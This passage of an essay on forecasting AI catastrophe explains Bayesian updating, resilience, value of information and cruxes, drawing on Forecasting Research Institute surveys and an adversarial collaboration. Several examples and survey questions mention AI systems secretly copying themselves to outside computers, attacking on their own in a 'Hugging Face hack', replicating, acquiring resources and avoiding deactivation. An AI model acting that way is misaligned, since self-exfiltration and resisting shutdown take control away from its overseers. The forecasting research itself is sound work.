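The rule applies to the forecaster's own expectations, and the estimate may well tend to move in one direction depending on the truth. In the example, the average posterior is 3.9% if the catastrophe is coming and 1.96% if it isn't. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* makes the general point that whatever a hypothesis gains on average when it is true, it must lose when its rival is true. Evidence therefore tends to move people towards the right answer, but they don't know in advance which answer that is.

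### Evidence can leave a forecaster less sure

More information can make a forecaster less certain, as the warning sign does here. It raises the credence in catastrophe from 2% to 5.8%, which is closer to 50%, so the forecaster is now less sure that the world will survive.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the credence. Uncertainty is therefore highest at a credence of 50% and zero at 0 and 100%. The forecaster's uncertainty starts at 0.0196. Seeing the sign almost triples it to 0.054, while not seeing the sign lowers it to 0.010. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.0192, so the information reduces uncertainty by only about 2% on average, and it increases uncertainty in one case out of five.

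Augenblick and Rabin also measure movement, by adding up the squared changes in the credence. They prove that a person who follows Bayes' rule should expect movement to equal the reduction in uncertainty. In the example, both average 0.00037. A forecaster who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is therefore probably reacting to noise.

This provides a check on forecasters that doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it could be used even for extinction. Someone who starts at 2% can lose at most 0.0196 of uncertainty, so their total movement should average no more than that. A total above 20 times this amount, or 0.39, should happen less than 5% of the time. If their credence jumps from 2% to 20% and back seven times, their squared changes add up to 14 × 0.18², or 0.45, and they are very probably updating badly.

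Augenblick and Rabin applied their measure to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' estimates moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Overreacting to news would produce this result, and so would forgetting the starting probability. The test can't show that a single forecaster moves too little, because someone who stays at 2% whatever happens might be ignoring the evidence or might have seen none that mattered.

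### Two people at 2%

How far people should move also depends on how they divide their belief among the possible chances. A *Beta distribution* is a convenient way to describe this. It spreads belief over every chance from 0 to 100%, and two numbers fix its shape. The numbers work like an imaginary record, so Beta(1, 49) represents 1 trial in which the event happened and 49 in which it didn't. The credence is the share of trials with the event, in this case 1/50, or 2%. To update, we add the real trials to the imaginary ones. (Laplace's rule starts from Beta(1, 1), one of several possible choices of prior.)

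Suppose the event is a billion-dollar accident caused by a newly released AI model. Unlike extinction, this can happen more than once. Clara starts with Beta(1, 49) and Dan with Beta(0.1, 4.9). Both estimates are 2% (1/50 and 0.1/5), but Dan's is worth only 5 imaginary releases instead of 50. Dan puts about 61% of his belief on chances below 0.1% and 6% on chances above 10%, while Clara puts only 5% and 0.6% on those ranges.

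| Evidence | Clara, Beta(1, 49) | Dan, Beta(0.1, 4.9) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2% | 2% |
| 50 releases, no accident | 1/100 = 1% | 0.1/55 = 0.18% |
| 1 release, 1 accident | 2/51 = 3.9% | 1.1/6 = 18% |

After 50 releases without an accident, Clara's estimate of the risk is more than five times Dan's. If the first release causes an accident instead, Dan's estimate becomes almost five times Clara's. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but Clara's estimate is more resilient, meaning that the same evidence moves it less.

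An interviewer can measure resilience by asking how far one accident would move someone's estimate. If it would rise from 2% to *x*, their current opinion carries as much weight as (1 − *x*)/(*x* − 0.02) releases. For someone who would go to 10%, that is about 11 releases. If they also say that 50 quiet releases would hardly change their mind, their two answers are inconsistent, at least under a Beta distribution.

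### When the number stays still

A credence can stay the same while the distribution behind it narrows. Suppose there is exactly one accident in 50 releases. Clara is now at 2/100 and Dan at 1.1/55, so both are still at 2%. But the standard deviation of Dan's distribution has fallen from 5.7 percentage points to 1.9, and Clara's has fallen from 2.0 to 1.4. Another accident in the next release would raise Dan's estimate only to 3.75%, whereas at the start it would have raised it to 18%. Someone who saw only Dan's unchanged 2% estimate might conclude that he had learned nothing from the 50 releases.

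New evidence can also widen the spread. If the first release causes an accident, the standard deviation of Dan's distribution rises from 5.7 points to 14.6. Dan had thought the chance of an accident was probably very small. The accident makes that much less likely, but leaves him unsure which of the larger chances is right.

When planning research, a forecaster can't claim the added confidence of a study before seeing what it finds. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition* includes a question about what distribution someone with a Beta(2, 2) prior should expect to have after two observations. The correct answer is Beta(2, 2), the prior itself. Each possible result leads to a narrower distribution, but in a different place, and averaging over the results restores the original spread. A common mistake is to answer Beta(3, 3), on the grounds that one success and one failure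 are the average result.

### When the likelihood ratio is a guess

The forecaster's probabilities for the warning sign may themselves be guesses. With the same 2% prior and 60% probability of the sign if catastrophe is coming, the posterior is 20% if the sign has a 5% probability in a safe world (a likelihood ratio of 12), but only 2.4% if that probability is 50% (a ratio of 1.2).

Someone who finds the two figures equally plausible should average the probabilities of the evidence, not the likelihood ratios. The average of 5% and 50% is 27.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.2 and a posterior of 4.3%. Averaging the ratios gives 6.6 and a posterior of 12%, which is too high. This method ignores the fact that most of the safe worlds in which people see the sign are ones where the sign is common.

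Tests of AI models don't supply the likelihood ratio. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is only an input to a risk model, because it leaves out matters such as who would want to cause harm and how. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to fill this gap with historical cases, reference classes and expert judgement. It concludes that if AI were found to raise the share of science undergraduates able to make a complex virus by 10 percentage points, and an operational study also found a significant effect, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 6. Reviewers arrived at similar medians, but all of the forecasts were highly uncertain.

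### Counting evidence twice

Two independent warning signs with likelihood ratios of 3 would raise the odds from 1:49 to 9:49, or 15.5%. But the signs may come from the same cause. Suppose that once the first sign has appeared, the second has a 90% probability if catastrophe is coming and an 80% probability if it isn't. The second sign's likelihood ratio is then only 1.125, and the final probability is 6.4%. As with the steps in a chain, the forecaster has to judge each new piece of evidence given the evidence already used.

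A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice by updating on other people's reactions to it. Carlsmith mentions experts signing letters or quitting their jobs as a possible reason to become more worried. A resignation is new evidence if the person knows something the public doesn't, but it adds little if they resigned over published test results that the forecaster has already taken into account. A forecaster can also count evidence twice by taking a prior from a recent survey and then adjusting it for an incident the respondents already knew about.

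### How people read near misses

In October 2026, a technician at a Siberian laboratory died, reportedly of plague. Russian authorities denied a laboratory accident. Astral Codex Ten's *Top Forecasters On The Plague* quotes a team of superforecasters called Sentinel, who estimated a 0.7% probability of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the following 12 months. They thought this unlikely because nobody knew of further cases, contacts had gone into isolation quickly and antibiotics can usually contain an outbreak. They also saw the incident as a reminder that leaks from laboratories, especially ones that make bioweapons, are a lasting danger.

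These two reactions are compatible, because a contained leak is evidence both that leaks happen and that containment works. Whether someone's overall risk estimate should go up or down depends on which of the two they were less sure about. Suppose Clara and Dan both think that such leaks happen once in 20 years and that one leak in 50 starts an epidemic, which makes the annual risk 0.1%.

Clara knows a lot about containment, but she bases her estimate of how often leaks happen on a single leak in 20 years. A second leak, which is contained, doubles her estimate of the frequency and barely lowers her probability that a leak escapes, from 1/50 to 1/51. Her estimate of the annual risk almost doubles, to 0.2%. Dan is confident about how often leaks happen but has little idea how well containment works, so he uses a Beta(0.1, 4.9) prior for the probability of escape. The contained leak lowers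 that probability from 2% to 1.7%, and his estimate of the annual risk falls to 0.083%.

People could disagree in the same way about the Hugging Face hack. Someone who doubted that AI systems would attack anyone on their own should become more worried. Someone who had expected such attacks, but doubted that anyone would survive one without serious losses, might reasonably become less worried.

### Quiet years

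The Beta calculation treats every release as a trial of the same process. If each new model is more capable than the last, 50 releases without an accident are weaker evidence about the next one. A rough correction is to count each past release as a fraction of a trial. If each counts as a tenth, the 50 releases count as only 5 trials, and Clara's estimate falls from 2% to 1.8% instead of 1%. Dan's falls to 1% instead of 0.18%. The tenth is another guess, because there is no data to calculate it from.

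Some dangers would produce no evidence until more capable systems arrive. Suppose someone estimates a 2% chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years, with 1% from systems like today's, spread evenly over the decade, and 1% from a type of system that nobody has built yet. If five years pass without a catastrophe and nobody builds the new type, half of the risk from existing systems has passed, but all of the risk from the new type remains. Their estimate for the rest of the decade is now about 1.5%. It would have dropped to 1.0% if the whole 2% had come from existing systems.

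According to Touzet and colleagues, laboratory tests of a model are unlikely to show with certainty how it will behave in other settings, or when it interacts with users and other systems. A good result is strong evidence about the future only if a dangerous system would probably have failed the test.

### Stating updates in advance

People can invent a likelihood ratio after seeing the evidence, so it helps to write down the planned update first. The 46 experts and 22 forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics did this between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article republished by Wish Pittsburgh. They estimated the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various capabilities by early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts and says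 the forecasters' answers were similar.

| Supposition | Probability of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against misuse of AI models and mandatory screening of genetic material orders | 0.4% |

The move from 0.3% to 1.5% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5. The experts' original 0.3% should also equal the average of their estimates with and without the test result, weighted by how likely they thought each outcome was. If we treat the medians as one person's views, that person can't have given the result more than a 20% chance, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The answers are consistent with this limit, as most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030.

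The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, so it doesn't imply that passing the test would cause all of the extra risk. If AI passes so early, it is probably also advancing quickly in other ways. Astral Codex Ten calls this a known flaw of conditional forecasts, because people who ask for them usually want to know about causes. The flaw matters to a government deciding whether to restrict one capability, but not to a forecaster who only wants to know what to believe once AI has passed.

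#### Whether the estimates rose

OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, so if the experts had revised their estimates as their own answers implied, the median would have risen to about 1.5%.

The institute's next survey shows no sign of such a rise, though the comparison is imperfect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey, which the institute began planning in August 2025. It included 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The new question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, which should, if anything, have raised the estimate.

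Parry and colleagues don't say whether any of the 77 had taken part in the earlier study. A less worried panel that started at about 0.06% could have made the full update and still answered 0.3%. Some participants may not have known about the test result, and others may have thought that new safeguards offset it. People answering a survey may also overestimate how much a hypothetical result would move them. To find out, the institute would have to ask the original participants again.

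#### An update that did happen

The survey accompanied a trial of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. Before seeing the result, the median respondent predicted that 12% of beginners would complete the main tasks with only the internet, and 27% with AI as well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 6.6% completed them with only the internet and 5.2% with AI as well. With 153 beginners in total, that is about five successes against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

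The institute then surveyed 65 of the 77 participants again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about two-thirds.

That is a small response to a surprising result. Four successes among 77 beginners would be over 200,000 times as likely at a true success rate of 5% with AI as at 27%, so the trial almost ruled out the median prediction. But it was weak evidence about an outbreak, which also depends on whether someone wants to cause one, what happens after the laboratory work, and what AI can do by 2028. The result was also only about three times as likely at 5% as at 10%, so the trial couldn't exclude a modest benefit from AI.

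One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), gives reasons why the trial may understate what AI can do. Beginners may be slow to learn how to use the models well, and 40% of them never uploaded an image, which might have helped them find their mistakes. Companies also released four new leading models during the trial. The author still thinks the result should lower most experts' estimates, because the experts had based them largely on benchmark scores.

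The participants' estimates also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and the range was much narrower in the second. People's estimates can converge without anyone becoming more certain of their own. The participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some may have moved towards the group.

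Parry and colleagues also recorded how participants expect future trials to change their estimates. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of beginners succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. The participants expect lower success rates with AI, with median predictions of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

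AI forecasters, too, have now predicted how much a piece of evidence would change their estimate. In September 2026, the four models behind the AIRO dashboard predicted how the leading AI system would score on an index of general capabilities on 10 March 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked each model to suppose that the score would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Under that assumption, their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the dashboard's figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the score is that high, anyone can check whether the estimate rises as much as predicted, provided the institute keeps the same four models.

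## Choosing which information to gather

Forecasters and governments don't have the time or money to look for every warning sign, so they have to choose what to find out next. The *value of information* is how much someone can expect the answer to a question to improve a forecast or a decision. These need separate measures because an answer can greatly improve a forecast without improving any decision.

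### What an answer is worth to a forecaster

The forecaster in the earlier example gives an AI catastrophe a 2% probability and is watching for an AI system that secretly copies itself to an outside computer. The forecaster thinks there is a 21% chance of this happening within the year. By Bayes' rule, the forecast will rise to 5.8% if it does and fall to 1.0% if it doesn't.

A common measure of how far a forecast has moved is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a forecast that moves from *q* to *p*, it is

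*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This is how much better a person whose credence is now *p* expects to do on the logarithmic score by reporting *p* instead of the old forecast. It comes to 0.0242 if the sign appears and 0.0030 if it doesn't. The average, weighted by the probability of each, is

(0.208 × 0.0242) + (0.792 × 0.0030) = 0.0074.

To interpret that number, we can compare it with the value of the most informative answer possible, which would reveal whether the catastrophe is coming. For a forecaster who puts the probability at 2%, that answer is worth 0.0980. The sign is worth 7.6% of that, so on average it removes about 7.6% of the forecaster's uncertainty. On Augenblick and Rabin's measure, *p*(1 − *p*), the same sign removes only about 2%, because that measure, like the quadratic score, hardly distinguishes between 1% and 2%.

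Dividing by the maximum also makes people with different starting forecasts comparable. Someone who starts at 0.1% is already so sure of survival that, on average, they would learn about a seventieth as much from even a perfect answer as someone who starts at 25%.

### What an answer is worth to someone making a decision

Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 (in billions of pounds, say) and a precaution that costs 3 would avert all of it. At a probability of 2% the expected loss is 2, so the precaution isn't worth buying. If the sign appears, the expected loss rises to 5.8 and the precaution is worth its price. Someone who waits for the sign will therefore pay 3 in 21% of cases and face an expected loss of 1.01 in the rest, for an average of

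(0.208 × 3) + (0.792 × 1.01) = 1.42.

Without the sign, their expected loss would have been 2, so waiting for the sign is worth about 0.58. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe was coming would be worth 1.94, because they would then lose 3 only in the 2% of cases where it was coming, for an expected loss of 0.06.

The sign removes 7.6% of the uncertainty whatever the precaution costs, but its value for the decision depends heavily on the price.

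| Price of the precaution | Best choice without the sign | Value of the sign | Value of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | Either | 0.78 | 1.96 |
| 3 | Don't buy | 0.58 | 1.94 |
| 6 | Don't buy | 0 | 1.88 |

At a price of 1, the precaution is worth buying even if the sign never appears, since the expected loss is still 1.01. At a price of 6, it isn't worth buying even if the sign does appear. In both cases the sign can't change whether to buy the precaution, so there is no reason to pay to look for it.

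These figures hold only if the precaution will work as well in a year as it does today. If it would avert only half the loss by then, buying it after the sign appeared would save 2.9, less than its price of 3, so the sign would be worth nothing. Waiting can even be worse than buying now. If the precaution costs 1.5, it is worth buying immediately. Waiting for the sign would still save 0.39 on average if the precaution would work just as well next year, because the buyer usually won't need to pay. But if it would avert only half the loss by then, waiting would cost 0.21 more on average than buying it now.

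Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute applied the forecasting measure to AI risk. That measure doesn't require assigning a value to human extinction, but a question that ranks high on it may still not help a government choose between policies.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues looked for more informative questions about AI than the ones people already debate on forecasting websites. They used *conditional trees*, which start from a forecast and branch at each event that would change it. Their 24 interviews produced 75 questions.

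Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer explained the idea, then asked for the person's probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and for the main factors that might raise or lower it. The interviewee then brainstormed events that could happen by a date such as 2030, were at least 10% likely, and would greatly raise the probability of extinction. They chose the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They did the same for two later dates, usually around 2050 and 2070, so the tree followed a path of increasingly strong warnings. If someone started with a very high probability, the interviewer might ask for reassuring events instead.

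Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, despite the 10% rule and a $1,000 prize for the most valuable questions. The interviewers later regretted not asking how likely each event was, since nobody can calculate the value of an answer without that probability.

A team that included the interviewers turned the ideas into questions with exact terms. One expert worried that AI systems might shut people out of ordinary life. In the finished question, this counts as having happened if, for example, by 2030 AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

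Eight superforecasters then rated the questions in two rounds. They spent about a minute on each question in the first round and about 20 minutes on each one that advanced to the second. They estimated the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if it happened. For comparison, they also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

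Interview questions due to be answered by 2030 removed about 1.2% of the raters' uncertainty on average, nine times as much as the popular ones. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference could have been due to chance. The best single question, which removed 6.34% of the uncertainty, was whether, by 2050, AI systems would kill more than a million people without any human intending it and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. Popular questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess removed almost none.

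Popular questions were always likely to do worse in this comparison, because people on forecasting sites mostly choose questions they find interesting in themselves. The comparison also favoured the interview questions because most had already passed a screening round based partly on quick ratings by the same eight people.

### How much eight raters can show

The 6.34% is an average over seven raters, and the question ranks first because of one of them. McCaslin and colleagues give more detail about the runner-up, the question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life, which removed 3.55% of the uncertainty on average. It removed 25% for one rater and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. Without that one rater's answer, the advantage over popular questions for 2030 would shrink from nine times to about six.

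The unusual answer was intentional. This rater gave the event a probability of 0.5%, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of the rater's total estimated risk came from the unlikely case in which AI does this. Finding out whether that case is real would therefore tell the rater a great deal. The researchers kept such answers in the average because one person in eight may represent a real school of thought.

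Some ratings changed a lot between rounds. In the quick round, every rater's answers implied that it would be worthless to know whether revenue from deep learning (the technique behind today's AI) would double every two years until 2030. In the longer survey, the same question ranked second among those due to be resolved by 2030. Raters also had trouble keeping their answers consistent. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance and an event a 10% chance can't say that the event would raise their estimate of extinction above 1%, because a 10% chance of a risk above 1% already adds up to more than 0.1%. The survey checked for this and asked people to revise their answers.

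Eleven experts worried about AI also rated the questions, though only four to six of them rated each one. Colleagues who knew these experts' views had screened the questions for them. A question drawn at random from the bottom half in that screening came second among the 2030 questions when the experts rated it, so the screening may have discarded better questions than it kept. The difference between any two questions was not statistically significant in either group.

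The value of each question on its own also doesn't show how several answers together would change a forecast. Seven of the superforecasters therefore gave a probability of extinction for each of the 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. Their average probability would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four dangerous events happened, and fall to about 0.3 times that level if none did.

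### Two camps look for a crux

A *crux* is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024; journal version December 2025) describes an attempt to find cruxes through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work on a joint study and try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change each side's view. The collaboration ran in April and May 2023.

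Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. Eleven other participants, mostly AI safety researchers, were much more worried. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's positions and looked for possible cruxes.

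| Median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Some accounts of the study, including Karger's interview, give the forecasts from the start, 25% and 0.1%, while the report's summary leads with those from the end. The question covered both human extinction and a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. People often describe both pairs of forecasts as probabilities of extinction alone.

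The debate explains little of the small convergence in the table. Six people in the worried group lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

#### Why so few people moved

Commenters on the 2022 tournament suspected that superforecasters didn't know the arguments for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking a sceptical group and a worried group to list each other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics, who argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, had left out the worried group's point that survival requires many things to go right. A forecast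 for 2030 can't easily settle whether to multiply the probabilities of the steps towards disaster or those of the steps towards safety.

A looser definition of catastrophe didn't remove the disagreement either. The worried group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. The groups differed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

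The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that anybody predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical evidence favours the other side. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough. The sceptics' doubt is some evidence against the 20%, but their forecasting records are for much shorter-term questions.

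Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% described a change in beliefs, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. These scholars generally had new experimental results to respond to, whereas the AI groups had only each other's arguments and two months of news. The survey reached nobody who had abandoned a collaboration, so it may overstate how well such collaborations work.

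### Measuring how far an answer would close a gap

A question's *value of discrimination* is how much someone can expect its answer to reduce the disagreement between two people. Both people can learn from an answer without coming closer to agreement.

Suppose Nina thinks an AI catastrophe is 20% likely and Omar thinks it is 0.1% likely. They also estimate the chance that evaluators will find by 2030 that an AI system can spread on its own and resist being switched off. Nina's estimate is 40% and Omar's is 1%.

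| | Nina | Omar | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| If evaluators find it | 30% | 5% | 25 |
| If they don't | 13.3% | 0.05% | 13.3 |

We need one probability for the finding to calculate the expected gap. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives a probability of about 7.6% here. The expected gap is then 14.2 points, which is smaller than the present gap, so this is a *convergent* crux. If the expected gap were larger than the present one, the crux would be *divergent*.

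Nina and Omar can each expect the other's forecast to move on average, but not their own. Nina, who gives the finding a 40% chance, expects Omar to end up at about 2% on average. Omar, who gives it a 1% chance, expects Nina to come down to about 13.5%. If they agreed on how likely the finding was, and Nina remained the more worried of the two, the expected gap would stay at 19.9 points. A crux can therefore close a gap in percentage points only if people disagree about how likely it is. The most and least worried participants in the tournament largely agreed about the near future, which helps explain why the groups were so hard to bring together.

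The actual measure uses a logarithmic scale instead of percentage points. It adds the logarithmic score Nina would gain by adopting Omar's forecast if Omar were right to the score Omar would gain by adopting Nina's if Nina were right. In the example, this sum is expected to fall from 1.10 to 0.74, a 32% reduction in the disagreement.

#### The best crux they found

No real question came close to that. The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 and studied four for about an hour each. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The worried group's median probability for this was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%.

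The researchers paired every sceptic with every worried participant and ranked the pairs by how much of their disagreement the question would remove. For the median pair, the expected gap fell by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

The sceptics' low starting estimate limits how far any question is likely to move them. Someone at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of learning something that raises their estimate to 1%, which is still far from 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if a single question could settle most of a dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

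People may also picture different events when they read the same words. When a question asks whether an AI system will resist being shut down, a worried participant may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a harmless incident that technically meets the definition. Or they may agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about its effects. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters on one such dispute, over whether AI that can automate AI research would transform the economy.

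### Which questions inform whom

The table shows how much of each camp's uncertainty answering some of the questions would remove. Rows from the conditional trees study give means and rows from the adversarial collaboration give medians, so the two columns can be compared, but rows from different studies can't.

| Question | Study | Worried experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030? | Trees | 1.26% | 3.55% |
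| Do developers shut down a costly AI system for seeking power by 2050? | Trees | 3.00% | 1.59% |
| Do evaluators find by 2030 that AI can replicate and avoid deactivation? | Collaboration | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Is there still no capable AI that passes tests of alignment by 2070? | Trees | 14.71% | 0.37% |
| Does AI match human intelligence by 2040? | Trees | 4.19% | 0.14% |
| Do experts think by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be practical and cheap? | Trees | 0.18% | 1.37% |
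| Does the US economy grow by at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030? | Collaboration | 0 | 0 |

Both groups would learn from whether AI systems do serious harm, seek power or escape control. The sceptics doubted theoretical arguments that AI systems would behave this way, so seeing it happen would worry them. The worried group thought there was a real chance of it happening by 2030, so several years without it would reassure them.

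Questions about alignment mostly inform the worried experts, and the same answer can move the two camps in opposite directions. If there were still no capable and aligned AI in 2070, the experts' probability of extinction would rise to 1.5 times its present level on average, while the superforecasters' would fall to 0.8 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this answer as a sign that nobody had built AI that capable, aligned or not. The sceptical superforecasters learn more from questions about weapons, because one of their main arguments was that killing everybody is very difficult.

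Of the adversarial collaboration's questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their estimates of the risk. The worried group's question was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates, and the sceptics' was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would rise to 5% or more. These questions show whom each group trusts, but they don't help much in deciding what to investigate, because the useful information would be whatever changed those people's minds.

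Forecasters will probably learn little from watching for a frightening event that they think will almost certainly not happen. For example, if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the sceptics gave such incidents only about a 0.25% chance. A government might still want a plan for them, because they could change which precautions are worth taking.

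The agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it looks, because all eight superforecasters in the conditional trees study had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and the worried experts came from its list of candidates. The answers were also unstable. The question about replication and deactivation removed 0.05% of the median sceptic's uncertainty when the sceptics thought about it for ten minutes, and 0.90% when they spent about an hour on a slightly reworded version.

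#### Questions that now have answers

Most of the tournament's AI questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has been able to score are about what AI can do, which both studies suggest is a weak guide to the risk. AI has since settled another such question, from the institute's expert panel, by solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Problems in 2026. The median expert had given this a 60% chance of happening by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues.

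That surprised many forecasters greatly, but the 2023 participants had not expected AI's progress in mathematics to change their minds about catastrophe. The worried group's median probability of catastrophe would be 20% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 23.75% if it didn't. For the sceptics, the figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. Knowing whether AI would solve such problems by then would remove 0.29% of the median worried participant's uncertainty and none of the median sceptic's.

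Most of the stronger cruxes are still unresolved. The Hugging Face hack is relevant to the question about replication and deactivation but doesn't settle it, because evaluators would have to conclude that AI models have all three abilities. Most of the collaboration's questions have deadlines in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking their participants for a new probability of extinction once the 2030 answers are known, and comparing it with the one their trees predicted.

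## What to report when no single number can be defended

Governments will have to make many decisions about AI before the 2030 questions resolve. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) think governments should make them without using any probability of human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay they republished in October 2026, they call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Other critics would keep the mathematics but report a range, or the strength of the evidence, instead of one number. A government that receives a range still has to choose a rule for acting on it, and different rules can lead to opposite decisions.

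### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor start from political legitimacy, the principle that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom. If it bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, the people who lose out can ask how it arrived at the probability behind the ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough for a forecaster to estimate its probability by counting similar cases. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory, as scientists can for asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

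That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by AI ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less.

A good track record can make a forecaster's judgment credible even without an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this doesn't work for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts from each to show which is better on the logarithmic score, and a trillion on the Brier score. This is partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in 100 is about an event rare enough for the 1% floor to matter. Comparing Ann and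 Ben, who answered the same questions, took only a few hundred questions, but no one can ask about even that many unrelated catastrophes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, which may lead unsure forecasters to raise their estimates. This second argument is weaker because, according to a footnote in the essay, the score rewards an unsure forecaster for reporting the mean of the possible chances instead of the median, and a decision requires the mean.

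### Why people keep using them

A government that refuses to state a probability can still act as if it had one. If it compares expected costs and rejects a precaution that costs 3 and would avert a loss of 100, it is treating the probability as less than 3%. It might reject the precaution for another reason, such as thinking it has no right to restrict people on the basis of a disputed theory. In that case, it should be able to say whether it would still reject the precaution if the probability were 50%.

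Narayanan and Kapoor make judgments of this type themselves. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction, which means comparing the risk with and without them. They also say Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimistic, which puts their limit at about 0.015%.

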